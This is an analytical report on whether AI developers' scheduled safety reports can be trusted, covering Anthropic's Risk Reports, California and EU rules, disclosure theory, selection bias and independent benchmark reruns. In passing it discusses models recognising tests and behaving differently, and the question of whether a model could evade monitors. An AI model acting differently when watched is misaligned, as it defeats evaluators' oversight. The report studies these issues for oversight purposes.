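# Can AI developers' scheduled reports on their own safety be relied on as evidence?

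## What developers report, how often, and what "reliable" means

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, then publish some of the results or send them to a government office. Most of this work is self-evaluation, meaning that the developer designs the test, runs it on its own system and interprets the outcome. At least 12 companies had safety frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that many governments support. Each framework describes the tests and safeguards a company intends to use as its models become more capable.

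For several years developers released test results mainly alongside new models. Some now also publish scheduled reports, which are safety reports due at set intervals whether or not the developer has released anything new. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one every three to six months. California law calls for summaries from large developers every three months by default, and a European code of practice has a six-month rule. Readers of these documents have to decide how far to trust a company's account of its own product.

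### What a safety evaluation measures

In a simple safety evaluation, a tester might write 200 harmful requests, such as requests for help making a poison, and send each one to the model. A grader, either a person or another AI model, marks each reply as a refusal or an answer. If the model refuses 190 times, its refusal rate is 95%.

That number depends on the tester's choices. Suppose the model refuses any given request 95% of the time, independently on each attempt. A user who asks ten times then gets at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer could accurately report either figure. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out all that a model can do through prompting, tools and repeated attempts. It depends too on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. Evaluation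 awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also affect the result. A model that recognizes a test may refuse more often than it would with an ordinary user.

Other tests measure a model's capabilities rather than how often it refuses requests. Anthropic's CoBench, for example, is an internal set of 449 real research and engineering problems from the company's own work, according to Lü Qian's 2026 article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*. A high score on CoBench is a warning sign because a model that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up the development of its own successors.

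Developers publish many such results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their tests and safeguards. A scheduled report instead describes the developer's models and precautions as they stood on a particular date. Anthropic calls its scheduled reports Risk Reports, and the one from August 2026 runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Much of the report is argument. In its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases an overall risk rating on eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

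The two kinds of document draw on each other. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low" and referred readers to the August Risk Report for the reason. An error in a scheduled report can therefore carry over into the system cards for later models.

### Three schedules

Anthropic voluntarily sets its own reporting schedule in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. (Anthropic has since written in a stock-market filing that it is considering a further update, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story.) Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date, the day up to which Anthropic claims the report is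 complete. This date may be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic may add more recent information but does not guarantee that it is complete.

Each report covers all the models that Anthropic offers to the public on the coverage date. It also covers internal models that Anthropic judges could pose risks significantly beyond those it has already reported, through either high-stakes misalignment or the automation of research. These include any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish an off-cycle update when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of either kind.

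Both situations concern new models. Under the policy, a safeguard failure on an existing model can generally wait until the next Risk Report. If a report's coverage date is 30 days before publication and the next report is published six months later, something that happens the day after the coverage date may not have to be covered in a Risk Report for about seven months. The time between an event or change and its appearance in a report is the reporting lag.

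Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then give final approval. They also decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, receive the report only after that decision. Their explicit approval is needed only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create to justify going ahead.

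California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a "large frontier developer" to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", according to the statute text on the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The developer chooses that other schedule and communicates it to the office in writing. Developers file the summaries confidentially, so the public cannot compare one quarter with the next. The clause covers "any assessment" the developer has made, but does not itself specify which tests an assessment must include. A developer must also publish a separate transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier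 model, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, according to its safety chapter's drafters on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, but developers sign it to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A signatory gives the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) then requires an updated report at least every six months for the signatory's most capable models on the market. The signatory may skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month, or if the model meets the Code's criteria for being "similarly safe or safer" on every systemic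 risk identified.

Developers sometimes have to act before the six-month rule requires it. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they must go through the Code's risk process at each major deployment decision, such as a new model or a significant update. Signatories must also update their report within a reasonable time whenever they have grounds to think that their case for a model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include serious incidents, near misses and material changes in how people use the model. If the developer itself changes the model, it must finish updating the report before it releases the change. Signatories must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of internal sign-off, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The Office may allow up to 15 business days if the signatory is acting in good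 faith and sends an interim report first. The public sees only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| | Anthropic's Risk Report | California's periodic summary | EU Model Report update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Anthropic's staff; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it | The large frontier developer | The developer that signed the Code |
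| What it covers | All public models on the coverage date, some internal models, safeguards and overall risk | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The signatory's most capable models on the market |
| How often | Every three to six months | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | At least every six months, with three exceptions |
| What calls for an earlier report | A significantly more capable or riskier model | No trigger in the interval clause; critical safety incidents go into separate reports | Grounds to doubt the safety case, including serious incidents |
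| Who reads it | The public, with redactions; at least 200 employees see the full text | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |

The reports differ more in which models they cover than in how often they are due. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, an internal system that appears to be more powerful than its best public model. California's summaries are specifically about such models, and the August Risk Report also discusses one. The European six-month update does not cover Model 2 because it is not on the market.

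Regulators have other channels for urgent news. Signatories of the European Code must send the AI Office an initial report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers use scheduled reports to put events in context, so these reports should not be relied on for urgent warnings.

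### How far the reports can be compared

A series of reports is most useful with standardised tracking, which means repeating the same tests and scoring them the same way so that readers can compare results over time and between developers. OpenAI attempts this with its Safety Evaluations Hub, a public web page of test results, but none of the three schedules prescribes a fixed set of tests. Anthropic's policy prescribes headings: threat models, evidence about capabilities and behaviour, safeguards, an overall assessment, and noteworthy changes since the previous report. European updates must include a changelog explaining how and why the report has changed. These rules make it easier to follow a developer's reasoning from one report to the next, but they do not make its scores comparable.

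Anthropic does repeat some tests, but they can rank the same models differently. Lü reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on CoBench, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic also places its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On that index, Mythos 5 ranks above Mythos Preview, the reverse of their order on CoBench, and Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error.

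Comparing developers is even harder. Other companies cannot run CoBench, since its problems come from Anthropic's internal work. The Epoch index has a public leaderboard, but Anthropic computes its own variant. Anthropic revised the wording of its Claude Mythos Preview *System Card* (2026) one day after publishing it, to keep readers from confusing this variant with the public index.

Developers have decent reasons for changing tests. Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests have become saturated, meaning that they no longer register improvements, and a developer that kept such tests for continuity would report no progress while its models improved. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped committing to tests named in advance, arguing that predefined tests may miss new risks and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The European Code also encourages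 such changes, since a material improvement in evaluation methods is one of the grounds for updating a Model Report. But when tests change, outside readers often cannot tell whether a different number reflects a different model or a different test.

The verbal rating is the most visible item repeated from one Risk Report to the next. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. The change is informative, but it records a shift in the company's judgement, which nobody can recompute as they could a refusal rate.

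### Five questions about reliability

"Reliable" covers several separate properties of a report, and each one can fail without the others.

A reported result is accurate if it is the result that the test produced. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company had described a change to the grading of a test called BenchCAD, but its published scores came from runs that did not yet include the change. It had also given alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the detailed section. A careful reader could have noticed the mismatched labels, but finding the grading error required access to the runs.

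A test is valid if it measures what the developer says it measures. Looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It named chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, in which the tester keeps the best of several attempts. The scores may have been accurate for those runs but too low as estimates of what the models could do. Anthropic considered the risk of a substantial shortfall small.

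A report can be incomplete whether or not the developer knows what it has left out. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. This affected 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging, which helps to explain why nobody noticed. Anthropic published a Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were off, but had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use. It discovered the fault only in April, so the February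 omission looks like ignorance rather than concealment, but either way someone reading the report in March would not have learned that the filters were off.

The August Risk Report shows a mild problem with timeliness. It covered the period up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, using the full 30 days allowed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between those dates, so complete coverage of a model customers were already using was not guaranteed when the report was published. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. How much a 30-day delay matters depends on how fast the models are changing.

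The last part is inference, the step from the evidence to the conclusion. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff entirely would score at least 85% on CoBench, well above Model 2's 62.8%. Even if the score is correct and the problems are realistic, the conclusion that Model 2 cannot replace the staff depends on the 85% estimate, which outsiders cannot check without seeing the problems. A reviewer can also doubt the argument for a conclusion and still accept the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low.

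A report can pass one of these tests and fail another because faults arise at different stages. In the example of the model with the 95% refusal rate, the figure is accurate if the developer counted correctly. But it is not a valid guide to the model's behaviour with real users if the model recognised the requests as a test. If all 200 requests were in English and the model is laxer in other languages, a report that leaves this out is incomplete, and recounting the refusals would not reveal the omission. If the developer updates the model the following week, the figure is out of date. Even a developer with none of these problems could still wrongly conclude that the model is safe, since one determined user may need only one answer.

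Improving a report in one respect can make it worse in another. Anthropic's early policy called for evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished a round three days late and said that the delay had allowed better elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. If Anthropic is right, the change made its evaluations less timely but more valid. The coverage date, new in version 3.4, involves a similar trade-off, since it allows a report to be up to 30 days old so that it is more likely to be complete. California's default interval is also three months, but it asks for a summary of existing assessments, which takes much less work than a new round of tests.

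Outsiders can also check some of these properties much more easily than others. They can judge most questions of timeliness from publication dates, and they can assess an inference if its premises have not been redacted. Checking accuracy usually requires rerunning the test or seeing its logs, and checking validity requires experiments on the test itself. Completeness is the hardest to check, because the developer may not have published the relevant records or, as with the disabled filters, may never have kept them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but observes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". External review and third-party verification could reduce that reliance. External review is an outside body's published judgement of a developer's report and the evidence behind it. Third-party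 verification is broader and covers any check of a developer's safety claims by a body the developer does not control, whether by review, rerun or audit.

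## Theory of self-reporting: incentives, selection and sampling

Someone who cannot see a developer's records can still draw conclusions from what the developer chooses to publish. Economists have modeled this problem with a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. In the simplest of these models, the seller reveals everything, even though no law requires it. AI developers' reports only partly meet the conditions for that result.

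### When silence is bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. They can count the apples after the sale, so the seller does not lie, but he may be vague or say nothing. Suppose he says a box holds at least six. If it held seven, he could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude it holds exactly six. If he says nothing, they conclude it is empty. A seller whose box holds any apples therefore does better by stating the number.

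Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result from what he calls a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best to disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

This reasoning applies well to scores on public tests when anyone can use the model being tested. Outsiders can rerun the test, so publishing a false score is risky, and a developer with a good score has strong reason to publish it. If a developer reports its score for three models in a row and omits it for the fourth, readers should suspect a poor result.

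Many claims in safety reports are much harder to check. An outsider cannot verify that an unreleased model has never evaded its monitors, and a careless developer could make the same claim as a careful one. Grossman finds that when buyers cannot verify claims and have no other signal of quality, they judge all sellers identical and pay them the same price. A good seller then gains nothing by making claims, so buyers can no longer infer anything from his silence.

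Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car was built, but can easily see whether it breaks down. A promise to pay for breakdowns would be expensive for a manufacturer of unreliable cars, so buyers can treat a full warranty as evidence of quality and the refusal of one as evidence against it. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for specified incidents. This would work worst for catastrophes, where the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Grossman's basic model also assumes that buyers do not affect the chance of a breakdown, whereas people can deliberately misuse an AI system.

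The argument from silence also requires readers to know what the developer knows. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that when the buyer is unsure what the seller knows, the seller is no longer pushed to disclose everything. Outsiders cannot tell a developer that never ran a test from one that ran it and disliked the result. When Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report left out the contractor platforms with disabled filters, the company did not know about the fault. Developers also have good reasons to withhold some results, since details of a biological-weapons test could help an attacker. A gap in a report therefore does not always reflect badly on the model.

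Fixed due dates solve part of this problem. If a developer reports only when it likes, six months without a report may mean that it had nothing to disclose. When reports have due dates, everyone can see if one is missing and ask why. A fixed list of tests, which all three schedules lack, would make a missing result just as easy to notice.

### Which results a developer would prefer

Developers have commercial reasons to want high scores on capability benchmarks, because high scores attract customers and investors. They have reasons to want low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a high score may oblige them to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. Both kinds of test can measure the same skill. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful to the programmers who maintain the software and to criminals who attack it.

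Bias can enter without anyone falsifying a result. If a model does unexpectedly badly on a coding benchmark, engineers will look for a fault in the harness, improve the prompts and run it again. If it does badly on a test of cyberattacks, the low score is welcome and fewer people have a reason to question it. Both scores may be accurate, but the team has put more effort into eliciting the model's best performance on the coding benchmark.

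Readers often cannot tell how much effort a developer put into eliciting a model's capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting checklist called STREAM. Many of the reports give basic information about elicitation, but readers may need more detail to judge whether the results approximate a model's true capabilities. When a developer publishes that detail, readers can compare how it ran its different tests. If it allowed a model 50 attempts at each coding problem but only one at each cyberattack, some of the difference between the scores comes from the number of attempts.

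### How far a pass should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a favourable report should change the odds that a system is safe. The new odds equal the odds before the report, multiplied by the rate at which safe systems get favourable reports and divided by the rate at which unsafe ones do. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a reader thinks a system has a 0.8 probability of being safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. The developer reports a pass with probability 0.98 if the system is safe and 0.6 if it is not. A reported pass multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.6, or about 1.63, which raises the probability of safety from 0.8 to 0.87. The report is only weak evidence of safety because the developer would also report a pass for most unsafe systems.

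An independent tester that passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones now examines the same system. Its errors are independent of the developer's. A second pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 4.75 and raises the probability to 0.97. Most of the gain comes from the tester's greater ability to catch unsafe systems. A tester that made independent errors but was as lenient as the developer would raise the probability only to 0.91.

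Suppose instead that the outside tester relies on data the developer supplies. It still passes 95% of safe systems, but it also passes 80% of the unsafe systems the developer has already passed, because both miss the faults that the data don't reveal. Its approval multiplies the odds that a system is safe by less than 1.2, raising the probability only from 0.87 to 0.89. A reader who assumed the two favourable verdicts were independent would be far too confident. Verdicts can also be dependent when developers pay outside evaluators, since payment may create a conflict of interest.

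Repeated testing by the developer raises the same difficulty. If four quarterly passes were independent of one another, each would multiply the odds by 1.63, and together they would raise the probability to 0.97, the same as with the independent tester. But if the test has a permanent bias, so that any system that passes once will always pass, the last three reports add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.87.

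Real tests probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of all unsafe systems have a fault that the developer's test can never detect, and that the test catches 80% of the other unsafe systems each quarter. An unsafe system still has a 0.6 probability of passing in the first quarter, as before. After four passes, the probability that the system is safe is about 0.88, and further passes could never raise it above 0.89, because almost all the remaining doubt concerns faults that the test cannot detect.

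Bad news from a developer deserves more weight than good news. In this example, the developer reports a failure for 2% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones, so an admitted failure lowers the probability that a system is safe from 0.8 to 0.17. For similar reasons, a reader can give more weight to Anthropic's raised misalignment rating than to an unchanged one.

These figures depend on the starting probability. A reader who began at 0.5 would reach only 0.62 after the developer's first pass. Two readers can therefore agree about the quality of a report and still disagree about whether the system is safe. The figures also depend on the pass rates, which readers can rarely observe. Independent reruns of developers' tests do offer some evidence of how inaccurate reported scores can be.

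### Choosing among results

Test scores vary from run to run, even when the model stays the same. If a developer runs a test ten times and the results follow a bell curve, the best result will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For a model that averages 50% with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will be about 53% and the worst about 47%. A developer could report the higher figure for a capability benchmark and the lower one for a danger test without making up either result.

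Selection of this kind could by itself let unsafe systems pass about as often as they pass the developer's test in the Bayesian example. In that example, an unsafe system passes the independent tester's examination 20% of the time. If a developer used an equally strict test, ran it four times independently and reported a pass whenever at least one run succeeded, an unsafe system would pass 59% of the time. The developer's report would be accurate and based on a good test, but it would provide only about as much evidence of safety as a report based on a weak test.

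Reporting the best result from several runs is sometimes appropriate. A test of dangerous capabilities often aims to find the most that a model can achieve, and an attacker can also try repeatedly, so reporting the highest score is the cautious choice. Reporting the highest refusal rate, however, makes a model look safer than it usually is. Readers therefore need to know how many runs there were and how the developer chose among them.

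Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found selection on a large scale at Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. An unstated policy let a few developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants privately before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues used simulations and tests on the site to show that choosing the best variant inflates a developer's score. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models are on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest.

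If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, the best would have scored about two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. They were different models, so some of the winner's lead may well have been real. Someone who sees only the published score cannot tell how much of the lead was luck.

One version of the persuasion game in Milgrom's paper fits this problem. The salesman has N pieces of data, but the buyer can take in only k of them, so the salesman reports the k most favourable. The buyer assumes that each unreported item is no better than the worst one reported, and discounts the product accordingly. He can do this only because he knows N. Ten good results are strong evidence if there were only ten results in total, but may be due to luck alone if there were 300. Readers of safety reports usually cannot verify N, a case Milgrom mentions but does not explore.

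The natural remedy is to make developers disclose how many tests they ran. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit the number of variants each developer can test in private, for example to three at a time. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes questions about whether a developer ran a test on earlier versions of a model without reporting it, and how the developer deals with "file-drawer" risks, meaning the risk that unfavourable results go unreported. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* favours having developers publicly register in advance an indicative set of results that could signal a substantial rise in risk. This would make it harder for them to decide, after seeing a score, that it did not matter. All of these measures still depend on developers reporting their own runs honestly,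 unless someone else keeps the logs.

### Failures too rare for a test to find

Even a complete and honest report cannot rule out failures that are too rare for the test to detect. Suppose a model completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the tester can exclude it with 95% confidence. The general approximation, called the rule of three, is that the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

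A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. That rate is an upper limit, and the true rate might be zero. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million uses would require about three million trials without a failure. A perfect score on 200 harmful requests excludes only failure rates above about 1.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A tester who takes 100 harmful requests and rewords each one 100 times counts 10,000 trials. If the model treats every version of a request the same way, there are only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.03% to about 3%. Attackers also search for wording that works, then share and reuse it, rather than choosing requests at random.

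Later reports could in principle add to the evidence. Four quarterly reports, each covering 10,000 new trials without a failure, would lower the limit to about 0.75 in 10,000, provided that the model and its safeguards had stayed the same. A developer that releases a new model every few months has to start the count again or argue that the new model is similar enough to the old one for the earlier results to count.

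### What fixed dates do

A fixed schedule stops a developer from reporting only when the news is good. It also lets readers compare one period with the next, to the extent that the developer keeps its tests the same. Anthropic's flexible interval leaves some choice over timing, since a company could publish after three months if things were going well and wait the full six if they were not.

Fixed dates also delay disclosure. If reports come out every six months and each covers events up to 30 days before publication, a change can go unreported for up to seven months unless the developer issues an off-cycle update. The average lag is about four months for changes that happen at random times: three months until the next coverage date and one more until publication.

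Publishing every three months would cut the average lag to two and a half months and the maximum to four. Abolishing the 30-day gap instead would cut each by only one month. Neither reform would help with a fault that the developer has not noticed, such as the disabled filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

Known dates also give a developer time to prepare. It could tighten its monitoring shortly before the coverage date and relax it afterwards, or postpone a risky internal use of a model until the day after. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, call this "window dressing". Their paper is part of a branch of economics that uses mathematical models to work out when an inspector should visit.

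In one model of inspections, the quality of a firm's product rises and falls over time, partly in response to effort that outsiders can't see. A regulator pays for each inspection, which reveals the current quality to the public, and the firm cares about its reputation. If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because a visit soon after the last one is unlikely to find anything new. If it mainly wants the firm to keep making an effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment, so that the firm never has a period when it can safely slack off. If both aims matter, the regulator should leave each firm alone for a period after an inspection, then inspect some firms at once and the others at random times.

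This suggests different timing for different parts of a safety report. What a model can do changes mainly when the developer trains or modifies it, so a scheduled assessment of capabilities can remain useful for some time. Safeguards such as filters and access controls need constant upkeep and can be switched off quickly, so surprise checks suit them better. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) summarises related work that is consistent with this, in which random inspections give the best incentives when the task is to avoid a breakdown, and predictable ones when it is to achieve a breakthrough.

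Achim and Knoepfle's own model comes closer to scheduled self-reporting. A firm reports whether it is complying with a rule, and an inspector can check the report at a cost and impose fines. If the inspector can commit to inspecting at random, random inspections cost less than fixed ones. If she cannot, fixed dates work better, because an inspector who expects honest reports is tempted to save money by not checking them. When the dates are known, the firm can see whether she inspected. An agency with a small budget and many developers to watch might face the same temptation.

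A firm that discovers a breach long before the next inspection may hope to repair it in time and never mention it. A developer that finds a broken safeguard five months before its next report could do the same. Early disclosure should therefore earn a lower penalty, which in the model removes the advantage of waiting. Occasional inspections also work only if breaches last for a while. In the model, as the firm moves in and out of compliance more often, the cost of enforcing the rule with predictable visits grows without limit.

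All these models include an inspector who can discover the truth. A scheduled report with no outside check keeps the reporting in Achim and Knoepfle's arrangement but lacks the inspection, so their reasons for expecting honesty do not apply. Random publication dates would not help much either if the developer still wrote the report. Surprise is useful only if someone else chooses the moment and examines the evidence, for instance by asking for the safeguard logs from a day the developer could not have predicted.

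Fixed and public requirements can also make better use of limited enforcement. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school examinations with the policing of speeding drivers. If the police have one patrol car for 100 roads and keep its location secret, drivers face a 1% chance of a fine on each road and may speed on all of them. If the police announce the location, drivers will slow down at least on that road. Lazear argues that when learning is hard for students, a school should likewise announce exactly what the test requires. An AI regulator with very few staff might achieve more by naming a few checks than by threatening to check everything, but developers could then neglect whatever it had not named.

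People adapt to inspection schedules in practice. In a field experiment with fish vendors described in *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable monitoring as under any other arrangement.

### When a test becomes a target

The content of a test can become as predictable as its date. Goodhart's law describes the consequence, which in its familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the words of the economist Charles Goodhart, quoted by Singh and colleagues, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

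Suppose a developer tests its model on the same 200 harmful requests for every report. After the first round, its engineers study the ten requests that the model answered and train it to refuse them. The refusal rate rises from 95% to 100%. Developers should fix known failures, but doing so this way makes the 200 requests a worse guide to how the model handles requests the engineers have never seen. The score may have improved more than safety has, and a reader cannot tell by how much.

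Keeping the questions secret, the obvious defence, may not always work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers, a regulator, a media outlet and several kinds of investor. The developers try to raise their scores on 13 benchmarks without knowing exactly how much each one rewards skills such as reasoning, coding or safety. They learn this gradually from their scores, and a developer that follows the scores invests in a different mix of skills from the one consumers need. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each benchmark's scores and the satisfaction of the users whose needs it most closely matched.

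In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, moving from public to private test material narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which skills the private material rewarded. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than a forecast, and they set many of its features by hand, including the mismatch between what benchmarks reward and what consumers want. Still, it makes it plausible that a developer can learn what a secret test rewards by watching its own scores, without ever seeing the questions. Regular reporting would give the developer those scores on a schedule.

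Changing the questions each time makes this kind of learning harder but reduces the comparability that makes a series useful. One compromise is to keep a fixed set of questions and add a fresh set of similar difficulty to every round. If the model's score rises on the old questions but stays flat on the new ones, the developer has probably been improving test performance more than the model's safety.

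## Independent reruns of developers' tests

The most direct way to check a published score is to rerun the same test on the same model. If a developer invented a score, miscounted or published only its luckiest run, an outsider will probably get a different result. Rerunning is easiest when both the test and the model are public, so the clearest evidence is about capability benchmarks rather than safety tests.

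### Published scores on a science test

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it chose the best model it had run on the test.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
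| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error indicates how far chance is likely to move a score. Epoch used a z-test, which divides each gap by its standard error. For GPT-5, a gap of 1.2 points divided by a standard error of 2.2 gives a z-value of 0.55. If only chance separated the two scores, a gap at least this large would appear about 59% of the time. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which means a z-value above 1.96 or below −1.96. None of the eight z-values came close to either threshold. The largest were 1 for Llama 4 Maverick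 and −1 for Mistral Large, and chance would produce values at least that far from zero about 32% of the time. Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare.

The test would miss modest inflation. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, a gap must exceed about 5 points to be significant, and a developer that inflated its score by that much would still go undetected about half the time. The z-test also accounts for random variation in only one of the two scores, although both can vary. Only seven of the scores in the table came from developers. Mistral had not published one, so Epoch used a figure from a third-party evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

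Six of the seven scores reported by developers are higher than Epoch's. Epoch does not pool the results, but the figures in its table give an average excess of about 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0. This is compatible with no inflation and makes an average inflation of more than about 3 points unlikely. The calculation assumes that Epoch's errors for different models are independent, which may not be quite true because every model answered the same questions. A small excess could also arise innocently, because developers know how to get the best from their own models and Epoch's standardised runs may get slightly less.

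A model may also score well because the test's questions and answers were in its training data. Repeating the test would not reveal this, since the memorized answers would raise the score again. Testers can instead use questions that could not have been in the training data. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports such a check, which confirmed DeepSeek-V3's performance on a held-out set of GPQA questions.

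On this evidence, developers report GPQA scores fairly accurately, as disclosure theory predicts for results that anyone can check. But GPQA measures scientific knowledge rather than safety, so a high score does not show that a model refuses harmful requests or behaves well when unmonitored. Even claims about reasoning can overstate what a GPQA score shows. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses GPQA as its example of a rigorous benchmark that people often cite to support inflated claims.

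### Low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities

Weak elicitation on tests of dangerous capabilities makes a model look safer than it is. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post from a project that tracks companies' safety work, gives three examples from 2024 and 2025.

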